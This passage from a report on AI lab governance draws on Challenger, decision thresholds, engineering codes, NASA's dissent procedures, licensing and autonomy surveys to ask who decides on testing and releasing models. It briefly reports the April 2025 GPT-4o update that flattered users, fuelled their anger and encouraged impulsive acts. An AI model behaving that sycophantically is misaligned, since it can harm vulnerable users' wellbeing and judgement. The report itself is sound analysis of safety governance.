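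The engineers had stronger evidence on cold than the two flights alone. Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But test motors fired on the ground at O-ring temperatures of 47 to 50°F had sealed without trouble. The engineers argued that nobody should launch so far outside the range of previous flights while the cause of the leaks was unknown, and they did not claim to have proved that cold was the cause.

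Boisjoly, who contributed to this reply, was defending his own work, but the point about the missing temperatures answers Tufte's main charge. Robison and colleagues also concede that the engineers could have presented their case better. A poor presentation reduces an engineer's influence, but the decision is still technical. A manager who finds the case weak can ask the engineers for a stronger one, or ask for more time so they can make it.

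### How much evidence is enough?

Lund attributed his change of mind to a shift in the burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening, he testified, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. The participants have since disputed whether the burden really shifted. If it did, the shift is enough to explain his reversal, since the same evidence can be too weak to prove a rocket either safe or unsafe.

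The philosopher Richard Rudner had argued in 1953 that no amount of technical skill can settle how much proof to require. The argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* has four steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
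4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner argued that people should want far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, even if a statistician could test both in the same way. By the same reasoning, an engineer who reports that a model "is not dangerous" has already decided how large a chance of error is tolerable. Engineers would then have a part in decisions about risk that management could not simply take over.

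Critics reply that experts can report a probability, without accepting or rejecting anything, and leave others to weigh the consequences. Engineers would then estimate the risk, and managers would decide whether to take it. The same estimate could inform several decisions. A 5% chance that a model is dangerous might be tolerable for a trial with a few trusted users but not for a public release.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Critics can answer that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a claim about it. A simpler, practical point in Rudner's favour is that engineers often have no number to report. When NASA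 asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, he said he couldn't. Under a strict rule that experts supply probabilities and managers do the rest, he would have had nothing to contribute.

### The cut-off

Suppose an engineer does have a number, and call it *p*, the probability that a model is dangerous. There are two possible mistakes. If the company holds back a safe model, it pays the cost of a needless delay, *D*. If it releases a dangerous one, somebody pays the cost of a missed danger, *M*. The expected cost of holding the model back is (1 − *p*) × *D*, and the expected cost of releasing it is *p* × *M*. Holding it back is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which rearranges to:

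*p* > *D* / (*D* + *M*)

The company should therefore treat the model as dangerous when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds the loss from delay divided by the sum of the two losses. The table shows how the same 5% estimate can lead to different decisions when people disagree about the size of those losses.

| Cost of delay | Cost of a missed danger | Cut-off | Expected cost of holding back | Expected cost of releasing | Better choice |
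|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.95 | 4.95 | Hold back |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | Release |

The engineer's estimate is the same in both rows, but the decisions are opposite. At an estimate of 5%, the decision switches from release to delay when a missed danger is more than 19 times as bad as a delay. An engineer and a manager could agree on every test result and still disagree about the release because one thinks a missed danger is 15 times as bad as a delay and the other thinks it is 25 times as bad.

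Lund's position is also strange under this formula, because a rule that stops a launch only when failure is at least 99% certain makes sense only if a needless delay is 99 times as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Nobody at Thiokol can have believed that, but they acted as if they did because they argued about proof and never discussed how bad each mistake would be.

The formula puts deaths and lost revenue on one scale, which many people would refuse to do. It also leaves out the option of testing for longer to get a better estimate, and the cost of delaying a model that really is dangerous. Including that cost moves the cut-offs only slightly here, to about 1.01% and 11.1%, so the two decisions at 5% stay the same.

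### Who may set the costs?

Managers usually know best what a delay would cost, because they see the budgets, contracts and competitors' plans. But the company bears most of that cost, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on people outside it. A manager who estimates both the cost and the harm has an incentive to underestimate the harm, and may do so unintentionally.

Engineers are better placed than managers to describe a danger, but they aren't experts on how much to give up to prevent it. Someone who knows how often a filter fails has no special knowledge of how many weeks of sales are worth losing to prevent one poisoning. Engineering codes offer rough guidance by putting public safety first. This rules out treating safety as just another business expense, but it doesn't set a ratio of lost sales to prevented harm, and an engineer who applied it without limit would never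 release anything.

Harris (1995), in *Explaining Disasters*, argues that the people at risk also have a claim to be told about unusual dangers and to have the chance to refuse them. NASA had consulted Challenger's crew about ice on the launch pad without fully explaining how serious it was, and Harris found no record that anyone had adequately informed them about the O-rings. He accepts that they might have chosen to fly anyway. NASA could have asked all seven astronauts, but an AI lab cannot ask everyone a released model might harm. A legislature or regulator would have to act on their behalf, and where neither has set a limit, the company sets one without their agreement.

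Whoever decides how bad each kind of mistake would be should do so before the results arrive. The wording of a rule can settle this without any figures. In the Astra decision described earlier, OpenAI acted on a finding that the model *might* have reached the Critical threshold. A rule that takes effect at "might" has a low cut-off and leaves the burden of proof with those who want to continue. Engineers can apply such a rule without judging how bad each mistake would be, and a manager who wants a higher cut-off has to argue openly for changing the rule instead of finding fault with the evidence after the results are in.

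### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem because it might affect mental health and emotional dependence, and withdrew the update within days.

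The update had passed most of its checks. According to the newsletter Interconnects, these included automated tests of ability, safety tests in high-risk areas, hands-on use by expert testers, and A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small set of real users and measured how long they used it and how they rated it. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Although OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, it had not told the testers to look for it and had no pre-release test that tracked it.

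*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI decided to launch the model because the A/B tests were positive. The programmer Simon Willison thought this was the biggest mistake, and in a blog post on OpenAI's explanation he criticised the company for trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the people who had used the model (Willison, 2025).

The launch was an engineering decision by the textbook's definition, because interpreting the results took expertise and the behaviour could hurt people. But the test works much less well here than in the valve example, where the engineer could point to a minimum specification, or at Thiokol, where the engineers could point to 53°F. OpenAI's testers had no agreed limit on flattery, so it is hard to say which standard the launch forced anyone to compromise.

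The dispute also wasn't clearly between engineers and managers. Technical staff usually design the automated tests, so the testers' unease conflicted with other technical evidence as well as with the users' approval. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether a manager overruled an engineer or the engineers themselves trusted the numbers more.

Suppose the testers' unease meant a 5% chance of a serious problem (the figure is invented). Waiting would then be justified if missing a serious problem was more than 19 times as bad as delaying the update unnecessarily. It could easily have been, because a short delay to a routine update would have done OpenAI little harm, and a great many people use ChatGPT, some of them in distress. On those assumptions, a vague feeling among experienced testers was enough to justify waiting, even though it proved nothing.

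OpenAI's changes moved in that direction. The company said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and flaws in a model's personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. These commitments lower the amount of proof a worried tester needs, but they don't give the tester the right to stop a launch, because someone else can still decide how worrying the evidence is.

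### Sorting the ten decisions

Affecting public safety is enough to make a decision an engineering one, so all ten sample decisions could qualify. Sorting them therefore depends mostly on how much business considerations should matter and whether deciding on business grounds would force engineers to breach a standard. The table gives a reasonable sorting, though engineers and managers might well dispute parts of it.

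| No. | Decision | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing the tests | Engineering | It takes expertise to know what a test can detect, and a missing test can hide a danger |
| 2 | Judging whether a danger threshold is crossed | Engineering | What a model can do is a technical question, as long as someone has already set the cut-off |
| 3 | Judging whether safeguards suffice | Engineering | Cost and schedule have no bearing on whether a filter would stop an attacker |
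| 4 | Pausing a training run | Mixed | Engineers can best interpret a warning sign, but a long halt also affects budgets and launch dates |
| 5 | Setting how long testing lasts | Mixed | Engineers can judge the minimum that the tests need, and any time beyond that is a matter of scheduling |
| 6 | Accepting residual risk and releasing | Mixed | The decision needs a technical estimate of the risk and a judgement about what the risk is worth |
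| 7 | Sharing findings with an outside evaluator | Mixed | An outsider may notice a danger that staff missed, but the company has legitimate secrets to protect |
| 8 | Publishing a safety finding | Mixed | Publication can warn other developers or help attackers, and it also affects the company's business |
| 9 | Refusing a customer or use | Management | Choosing customers is ordinary business, as long as serving them breaches no safety standard |
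| 10 | Declining to work on a task judged unsafe | Mixed | Whether the task breaches a standard is a technical question, but staffing it is management's job |

Decision 6 differs from the Challenger launch, which the textbook calls an engineering decision, because Thiokol's engineers had reported a specific limit and the launch went far beyond it. If a lab's engineers report that the safeguards meet the agreed standard, management can reasonably decide whether the remaining risk is worth running. If they report that the safeguards fail, releasing the model would force a breach of that standard, and the decision becomes an engineering one.

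Decision 9 can change in the same way. A lab that turns down a customer because the contract would distract its staff is making a business decision. If the customer wants the filter against biological weapons removed, the lab needs its engineers' judgement about what the model could then do, however much the customer offers to pay.

For decision 10, the test can help show whether an engineer has a professional reason to refuse, but her manager can still give the work to someone else.

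## Decisions that professional standards reserve for engineers

The textbook's test depends on whether a decision would force an engineer to breach a standard, so anyone who applies it has to know what the standards require. Engineering codes cover bribery, advertising, fees and much else. What matters here is which decisions they give to the engineer, and what she has to do if someone overrules her. A code can give her any of four things:

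- *A right to decide* means that her answer settles the matter.
- *A duty to object* means that she has to tell her employer that she disagrees, and why.
- *A duty to notify* means that she has to tell someone beyond the manager who overruled her, perhaps outside the company.
- *A right to refuse* means that she may withhold her own work or signature, although somebody else may then do the job.

An engineer who has everything except the right to decide can lose every argument and still have met her profession's standards.

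### What the codes require

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires an engineer to notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate" if they reject her judgement and this endangers life or property. She may approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards. If the employer insists on a plan that doesn't conform, she must refuse to sign it, notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

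Ontario has put similar duties into law. The regulation in Professional Engineers Ontario's *Professional Misconduct* applies when a "non-technical authority" overrules an engineer who is responsible for the technical adequacy of a piece of work. The engineer must clearly explain the expected consequences to her employer. Failing to do so is professional misconduct, and she can lose her licence for it.

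Three other codes are closer to AI work. Members of IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, agree to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public", though their code doesn't specify whom to tell. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires computing professionals to report any signs of risk that might lead to harm. The third is the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* for software engineers, which a joint task force with ACM wrote in 1999. It is the only one of the five codes with a clause on approving software.

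| Standard | Duty to object | Duty to notify | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE code | Advise the employer if a project seems likely to fail | Tell the employer and any other appropriate authority when a rejected judgement endangers life or property | Refuse to sign work that breaches standards, and withdraw if the employer insists |
| Ontario's misconduct rules | Explain the consequences when a non-technical authority overrules the engineer | Correct or report anything that may endanger the public | Refuse to sign work that the engineer has neither prepared nor checked |
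| IEEE code | Offer honest criticism of technical work | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public | None stated |
| ACM code | Report signs of risk | Consider whistle-blowing if leaders do not act | None stated |
| Software engineering code | Report significant problems to the employer or client | Disclose dangers to appropriate people or authorities | Withhold approval without a well-founded belief that the software is safe |

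The table has no column for a right to decide because none of the five codes gives an engineer the power to stop a project. The only decision they reserve for her is whether to approve work herself. The rights to refuse are really duties, since the codes forbid her to sign certain work but contain little about what her employer may do to her for refusing. The software engineering code goes further than the others by prohibiting managers from asking a software engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code, or punishing anyone for raising ethical concerns.

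Ontario's duty to object applies only when a non-technical authority overrules an engineer, so it would rarely apply at a frontier lab. It would cover an engineer overruled by a chief executive with a background in sales, but not one overruled by a chief scientist. When Jared Kaplan, a physicist by training, decides a safety question at Anthropic, an engineer who disagrees has been overruled by a technical authority. NSPE's duty to notify applies whoever overrules the engineer. In one case the NSPE ethics board considered, an engineer rejected a shipment on safety grounds and his supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled him. When the engineer took his concerns to senior management, the supervisor fired him, and the engineer then told a federal agency.

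The codes are vague about how far the duty to notify extends. In another case before the NSPE board, an engineer warned a town supervisor about a danger and the supervisor did nothing. The board wrote that such cases have "no black and white standard". According to the ACM code, whistle-blowing "may be necessary" if leaders do not act, but careless reporting can do harm, so a professional should assess the situation first.

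Confidentiality makes decisions 7 and 8 (sharing findings with an outside evaluator and publishing them) even harder. One NSPE clause forbids engineers from revealing information without the employer's consent unless the law or the code authorises or requires it. A later clause forbids them from disclosing confidential technical processes and has no such exception. An engineer who took test results to an outside evaluator could cite the exception in her defence, but her employer could still accuse her of breaking the later clause.

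### Licensing and responsible charge

An engineer's refusal has more effect when the law requires her approval. American states license engineers on the basis of education, exams and experience, and the plans for many public works need a licensed engineer's seal. The engineer who seals them must have been in "responsible charge", meaning she personally directed the work and is accountable for it. NSPE's code likewise forbids engineers to sign plans prepared outside their "direction and control".

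One engineer may seal a whole project, as long as the qualified engineer who prepared each technical part has sealed that part. If a lab used this system for a model release, a biosecurity specialist might sign the assessment of biological risks and a security specialist the assessment of cyberattack skills, while a third person would be responsible for the whole release.

An engineer's seal is closer to a right to decide than anything in the codes, because work that legally requires a seal can't go ahead without one. But an engineer who withholds her seal doesn't control whether another engineer seals the work.

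Ontario's rule on seals is looser than NSPE's because it allows an engineer to sign a document she has checked but not prepared. The difference would matter at a lab where AI agents write and run many of the tests. An engineer who only reviewed an agent's finished report could sign it under Ontario's rule, but NSPE's would require her to have directed the work.

Licensing boards have begun to address AI, mainly as a tool that engineers use. In 2025 NCEES, the national council of American engineering licensing boards, adopted the position that licensed engineers keep ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI and must independently check its output. Idaho's board sent the statement to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. The position applies to licensed engineers who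 use AI, for example to size a beam, but not to the people who build or test the models, who do not need a licence.

### NASA's technical authority

NASA gives some engineers formal authority that does not depend on a licence. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the investigation board recommended an independent technical engineering authority. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes the system the agency built in response, which has separate authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health.

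Under NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2020, last revised December 2023), project managers run a project and are responsible for its outcome. Technical authorities oversee it from outside the project's chain of command, with separate funding and powers delegated from the agency's head, the Administrator. The technical authorities decide whether to grant a waiver when a project wants to depart from one of their technical requirements. Their right to decide is limited, however, because the project manager is still "ultimately responsible" for the project's safe conduct.

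A lab could copy this by letting a technical authority decide whether a team may skip or shorten a required test. Management could still decide whether to release the model, but it could no longer quietly cut testing to launch earlier.

The person who holds this authority is supposed to give the project manager the engineering community's response, which is "not necessarily" her own view, according to NASA Goddard's training presentation *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). At another NASA centre, Ames Research Center, engineers can raise dissents and request waivers through a reporting chain independent of project management.

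Anyone at NASA who disagrees with a decision has three options: agree to it anyway, disagree but fully support it, or raise a Formal Dissent. A Formal Dissent has several steps:

1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to go through the formal process and onto the record.
2. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, along with their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present their views together to the next level of management.
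4. If the dissenter is still dissatisfied, she can appeal upwards, as far as the Administrator.

A manager who rejects the dissent while an appeal is possible must explain why to both the dissenter and the manager's own superiors. The procedure therefore gives an engineer the right to be heard and to be given a reason, but not the right to decide.

NASA's experience with Boeing's Starliner spacecraft shows how much depends on the people running the system. Several thrusters failed as Starliner carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024, and NASA had to decide whether the spacecraft could safely bring them home. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the investigation report that NASA released in February 2026, which drew on 66 interviews. Some interviewees felt they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared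 arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill".

The dissent procedure was also weak because it required a decision to oppose. Russ DeLoach, then NASA's safety chief, told reporters that there had been nothing to dissent from, according to an earlier article in The Space Review. Most people thought the data needed more work. An engineer who thinks a test was too short is in a similar position, because she may have no decision to appeal until shortly before launch. NASA eventually brought Starliner back without a crew, so the cautious side won despite the bad meetings.

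The system's independence may also be changing. Under the handbook, authority over engineering passes from the Administrator to the associate administrator, and then to the chief engineer. In May 2026, NASA gave the last two posts to the same person, which it said would protect "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions" (NASA, 2026). The heads of NASA's missions now report directly to the Administrator, so the new chief engineer is not in their line of command. But he is also one of the agency's most senior managers and has his own reasons to care about schedules. Engineers also have one fewer independent person to appeal to.

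### From a clause to a survey question

A survey of AI engineers could apply Davis's idea of starting from the profession's standards by following four steps. The example used here is the software engineering code's clause on approving software.

1. Extract the clause. Software engineers should approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe", meets its specifications, passes appropriate tests, and does not reduce quality of life or privacy or harm the environment.
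2. Turn it into a decision item. A respondent might accept some of these conditions and reject others, so the item should cover only safety. "Approve" could mean signing one's own assessment or authorising the release, and the item has to specify which. It becomes "whether to approve the safety assessment that you led".
3. Ask whether the respondent accepts the duty.
4. Ask whether the employer lets the respondent meet it.

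The scenario also needs care. If a manager asks an engineer to sign a statement that she knows to be false, nearly everyone will say she should refuse, because lying is wrong in any job. The survey would learn nothing about professional judgement. A better scenario has inconclusive evidence and a manager who understands it:

> You led a two-week test of a new model's safeguards against misuse. Nobody on your team got past them, but you had planned for six weeks and think two is too short to show that they are adequate. Your manager has read the results and thinks they are good enough. The release is next week, and the manager asks you to approve the safety assessment.
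>
> A. Do your professional responsibilities require you to withhold approval?
> *Yes / No / Not sure*
>
> B. What would most likely happen at your company if you did?
> *The release would wait / A more senior person would decide, with my objection on record / Someone else would approve the assessment / I would face pressure or a penalty / Don't know*
>
> C. Who should have the final say on whether to release the model?
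> *Engineers / Management / Both, so that either can stop it / Someone outside the company / Not sure*

Question A comes from step 3 and question B from step 4. Question C is needed because the clause reserves only the engineer's approval, so an engineer can accept that duty without claiming the release decision. An engineer who answers "yes" to A, "someone else would approve the assessment" to B and "management" to C accepts the duty, can meet it, and leaves the release decision to her managers. Her refusal to approve may not change the outcome, but she has kept her professional autonomy in Davis's sense. An engineer who answers "yes", "I would face pressure or a penalty" and "engineers" also accepts the duty, but can meet it only by facing that pressure or penalty, and she claims the release decision as well.

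The words "well-founded belief" put the burden of proof on whoever wants approval. Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, likewise argued from the Challenger launch that managers should expect proof that a project is safe and never ask staff to prove that it will fail. A respondent who answers "no" to question A may reject that burden of proof, or may just think two weeks is long enough. A follow-up question about the shortest acceptable test would distinguish between these two reasons.

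The survey shouldn't mention the code until the end, since respondents may agree with a rule because it sounds official. Asking then whether they had heard of the code would help show whether their answers came from it or from somewhere else.

Other clauses would provide survey questions on several of the ten sample decisions. The software engineering code's clause on "adequate testing" fits decisions 1 and 5 (choosing the tests and deciding how long they last), and the duties to disclose danger fit 7 and 8. But the codes don't specifically address pausing a training run and barely address turning down customers, so a survey based only on them would miss some of the decisions engineers and managers are most likely to disagree about.

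### Do these standards bind AI engineers?

Most AI engineers are not licensed, though some may hold licences from earlier careers. They don't need a licence to build or test a model. NCEES introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it.

Joining ACM or IEEE is voluntary, and ACM's enforcement procedure applies only to its members, so the most it can do to an engineer is expel her. Donald Gotterbarn, who led the team that wrote ACM's 2018 code, said that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under its previous code, but "it didn't happen a lot". He told Xconomy, in *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), that ACM now preferred to talk to people about their decisions. By contrast, *Public safety, health, and welfare* (1980), in the Indiana Administrative Code, legally requires licensed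 engineers to notify their employer and any other proper authority if someone overrules them and endangers the public.

The codes would offer limited help even if they were binding. The most relevant passage, in the ACM code, calls for "extraordinary" care over risks in machine learning systems. Under that passage, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them often or not deploy it. An engineer could reasonably cite this to oppose a release without continued monitoring, but not to show that a test needed six weeks or that a particular score meant a model had crossed a danger threshold.

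Some people want to give AI engineers legally binding duties. *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), by the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, proposes compulsory licences, standards written by an independent body of AI engineers, and penalties that include losing the licence. Engineers could also be sued for malpractice. Sharma argues that this would protect them from their managers, because a company that forced an engineer to break the standards would risk being sued itself. She compares this to a hospital, which can cut its budget, but not if the cut would force doctors to commit malpractice. A law journal article making the same proposal, quoted in *Licensing AI Engineers* (Security Boulevard, 2024), describes "wresting control over information and system design away" from companies.

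A licence would protect an engineer who objected to a schedule that broke the standards, but not one who objected to a lawful release that she thought unwise, so Sharma overstates its power in saying that a licensed engineer would hold "the trump card on development decisions". Sharma also leaves it to the licensing body to define "building AI", which would determine who needed a licence.

NSPE takes a similar position. On its website in 2026, it called for people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. In earlier comments to the US standards agency NIST, it asked for a licensed or certified person with authority to approve or reject an AI project's methods. It also asked federal agencies for third-party checks with a professional engineer in responsible charge, according to another NSPE statement.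 NSPE's members could gain work from such rules, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

The licensing boards are more cautious. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), the organisation's president, Elizabeth Beckett, considered how to design licensing from scratch. She wanted to examine where emerging fields outside the current system put the public at risk, but she did not want to license everything. Her examples of new fields included cybersecurity and data centre design, but not the training of AI models. She also suggested judging competence partly by portfolios, project experience and peer assessment, which might suit AI engineers better than an exam that could be out of date within months.

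Private certificates are easier to create. In January 2026, a credentialing organisation that calls itself the Artificial Intelligence Board of America opened registration for a "Chartered AI Engineering Professional" title (ARTiBA, 2026). A title like this may help someone find a job, but an employer can ignore it, and it gives the holder no authority over a release.

### Professional judgement or personal opinion?

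AI engineers have no organisation of their own that fits Davis's definition of a profession. They could adopt the software engineering code, but there is little sign that they have.

This makes their professional claims hard to measure. A professional judgement differs from a personal opinion because other members of the profession can check it against a shared standard. If one engineer thinks two weeks of testing is enough and another wants six, and they have no standard to settle it, each is only reporting a preference. A survey could count these preferences, but it couldn't show that either engineer was claiming a professional right to decide.

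Sharma answers a similar objection by saying that professions begin with crude rules against the worst practices and improve them over time. She points out that AI engineers already have methods for finding bias and for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. She admits that a regulation could require red-teaming but couldn't distinguish good work from perfunctory work. She relies on engineers to make that distinction, and they would need to agree on it.

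Canadian disciplinary law offers a way to decide whether working norms count as professional standards. According to Ng Ariss' *Proof of professional standards* (2014), a hearing panel can find an unwritten standard from evidence of a common understanding within the profession, or deduce one from the profession's fundamental values. Panel members may not invent a standard from their own opinions. Working norms can therefore count, but someone has to show that practitioners share them.

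The labs' safety frameworks are only partial evidence of a professional standard. Most of the frameworks METR compared set capability thresholds, which suggests a common practice. But management approves these documents, and engineers may follow them only because their employer requires it. Stronger evidence would be a norm that engineers at different labs would still follow after their own company dropped it.

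Engineers would probably agree on some norms. Few would be likely to defend a colleague who hid failed tests or changed the results to meet a deadline. They seem much less likely to agree on how much testing is enough, given that Anthropic found its own threshold assessments more subjective than it would like.

A researcher could check whether engineers share a standard for test length by giving engineers at several labs the same model description and test plan, and asking each separately for the shortest test they would accept. If most chose between five and seven weeks, an engineer who objected to a two-week test would be applying a shared standard, even though nobody had written it down. If the answers ranged from three days to three months, she would be giving her own opinion, which might still be better informed than her manager's.

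## Questionnaires that measure who decides and who should

Researchers have surveyed employees about their control over decisions since the 1950s, mostly in factories, offices and hospitals. A researcher who wanted to survey a frontier lab would have to adapt one of these questionnaires, and could easily choose the wrong one because they measure different things. Some measure which decisions employees claim as their own, while others measure formal authority or influence. Several of the best known measure only how much freedom people have in their work generally.

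### General freedom at work

The sociologist Richard Hall published a scale of professional attitudes in 1968, using answers from 328 people in eleven occupations, including engineers, physicians and stockbrokers. It has 50 statements, ten for each of five attitudes, one of which is autonomy. Respondents mark how well each statement describes them, on five points from "very well" to "very poorly". In 1972 William Snizek added answers from 566 engineers, physicists and chemists, and showed that 25 of the statements were almost as reliable as all 50. The reliability of the whole scale fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 in Hall's data, and from 0.80 to 0.78 in Snizek's.

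Five of the remaining 25 statements concern autonomy. The two positive ones are "I am my own boss in almost every work-related situation" and a statement that respondents make their own decisions about what to do at work. The other three are that respondents have little chance to use their own judgement, that their decisions are "subject to review", and that other people review most of what they decide. Researchers reverse the scores for these three because they describe a lack of autonomy.

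In *Professionalism Among Medical Practitioners*, Wimmer (2007) tested the shorter scale on 44 physicians in Virginia. The autonomy statements had low reliability, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.45. Alpha measures how closely answers to a set of items go together, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Wimmer scored a neutral answer as 0, below the strongest disagreement, which may have lowered the alpha.

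The statements about review would give misleading scores at a frontier lab, however reliable they are. An engineer whose colleagues check every safety assessment would score lower than one whose assessments nobody reads, although most people would think the first engineer's team more professional.

Newer scales divide autonomy into parts. In 1985, James Breaugh published a questionnaire with nine statements, three each on methods, scheduling and criteria (the goals and standards of one's job). Respondents rate their agreement on a seven-point scale. Typical statements are "I have control over the scheduling of my work" and "I am able to modify my job objectives". The criteria statements are close to what Bailyn called strategic autonomy. *Further investigation of the work autonomy scales* (Breaugh, 1999) reports two more studies of the questionnaire. *How Having a Calling Leads to Job Crafting*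 gives a reliability of 0.90 for a nine-item scale with the same three parts.

Morgeson and Humphrey (2006), in *The Work Design Questionnaire (WDQ)*, also divide autonomy into three parts: scheduling, methods and decision-making. They tested their questionnaire on 540 people in 243 jobs. The decision-making items are very general, which limits their use in a study of safety. For example, respondents rate whether the job lets them make a lot of decisions on their own, without specifying which decisions.

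An engineer's score on Breaugh's nine statements doesn't show whether she can stop a training run or a release, or who she thinks should decide on a release. An engineer who chooses her methods, sets her hours and can even change her objectives would strongly agree with all nine, even if she couldn't stop anything and only the chief executive could stop a release. A colleague at the same lab who works fixed shifts from a checklist would score near the bottom, even if he were on call for alerts and could stop a training run under a procedure like OpenAI's.

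Van Triest and Williams (2024), in *Following the chain of command*, found some evidence for this difference in a survey of 215 heads of units in professional services firms such as consultancies and accountancies. The unit heads rated four statements about their staff's freedom, for example to choose methods and schedule their days, and five about the unit's own authority over matters such as hiring, budgets and large investments. On a seven-point scale, staff freedom averaged 5.59 and the unit's authority averaged 4.69. A factor analysis, which groups items by how people's answers vary together, separated the two sets.

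The correlation between the two scores was 0.42, so each explains only about 18% of the variation in the other. Even the unit's authority mostly belongs to its manager, so a high score on either would not show that the staff could stop anything.

Mastekaasa notes in *How important is Autonomy for Professional Workers* that many researchers use "professional autonomy" more or less as a synonym for autonomy at work in general. A press release saying that a lab's engineers "report high professional autonomy" might therefore mean only that they have some control over their hours.

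### Influence

The psychologist Arnold Tannenbaum developed the best-known way of measuring influence, the control graph. Employees rate how much "say or influence" each group has over what goes on in their department, on a five-point scale from little or none to a very great deal. The researcher plots the average rating for each group, with the levels of the hierarchy along the bottom. The slope of the line shows how influence differs between levels, and its height shows the total amount of influence.

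The total influence in an organization can vary, because one group can gain influence without another losing it. *Control in Organizations* (Tannenbaum, 1962) reports a comparison of two power plants, one newer and more automated than the other. Workers at the newer plant rated their own influence at 3.12, against 2.64 at the older one, and their foremen's at 3.51, against 2.42. The front office scored about 4.5 at both plants. The wording of the question differed slightly for each group, so comparisons between plants are more reliable than comparisons between groups.

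Engineers and managers at a lab could both gain influence, perhaps because the managers started reading the test reports before deciding. A scale that runs from "management alone" to "engineers alone" can't show this, because it records any gain for one group as a loss for the other. To detect it, a survey should have respondents rate each group's influence separately.

The same method can measure claims to control if employees also rate how much control each group *should* have. Several thousand workers gave these ratings, and in 98% of their organisations the average worker thought workers had less control than they should. When researchers asked supervisors the same questions, no group of supervisors thought workers should have more control. On average, though, the workers also thought managers should have more control than workers, so most wanted more influence but not the final say.

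At one Norwegian factory, by contrast, workers were asked about a single decision, how to set piece rates (the pay for each item produced), and they thought they should have more control over it than management. This is weak evidence because it comes from one factory, and both the country and the wording of the questions differed from the others. But it suggests that people who generally accept management's lead may still claim particular decisions, and a general question would miss those claims.

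### Formal authority

In the 1960s, a group led by Derek Pugh at Aston in Birmingham measured how far organisations centralised their decisions. They listed 37 recurring decisions, such as whom to promote, which suppliers to use and whether to work overtime. For each one, they found the lowest level in the hierarchy whose approval was enough for people to act, even if someone higher up routinely confirmed the decision later. They scored the levels from 0, for the people doing the work, to 5, for someone above the chief executive, and added up the scores, so a higher total meant a more centralised organisation.

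A lab could use the same method with its own levels, from 0 for an individual engineer to 5 for the board. It would need separate entries for starting and stopping training runs. Under OpenAI's alert procedure, the on-call teams may pause a run, so pausing would score close to 0, but starting a costly run could well score 4. With a single entry for "training runs", the researcher would have to choose one score or average them, and the average would be wrong for both decisions.

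The Aston method deliberately leaves out opinion. It can show that an engineer is allowed to stop a run, but not whether she thinks engineers should have that right or whether a manager would talk her out of using it. In the 1970s, Johannes Pennings and others found that other measures of how influence is distributed sometimes gave conflicting results. One possible reason is that influence varies as much between the parts of an organisation as between organisations, so the result depends on which part the researcher asks.

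Some surveys measure how much authority managers say they delegate. In van Triest and Williams' survey, unit heads reported giving staff more freedom when the work had fewer established procedures and more exceptions, and when the heads had more authority from above. They reported giving less when the unit had many clients, which the researchers took as a sign that the work was hard to monitor. Safety testing at a frontier lab has few settled procedures and many exceptions, so these results suggest that managers would give engineers a good deal of freedom over it. But the survey covers only managers' accounts, and their staff might have answered differently.

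### Claims, and the gap between claims and practice

Nursing researchers have come closest to measuring claims to authority one decision at a time. Mary Blegen and colleagues published a survey in 1993 that listed 42 decisions, half about caring for patients and half about running the ward, to find out which ones nurses wanted to make alone and which they wanted to share. Some later users of the list had nurses answer on a scale from "never" to "always", which doesn't distinguish deciding alone from sharing the decision.

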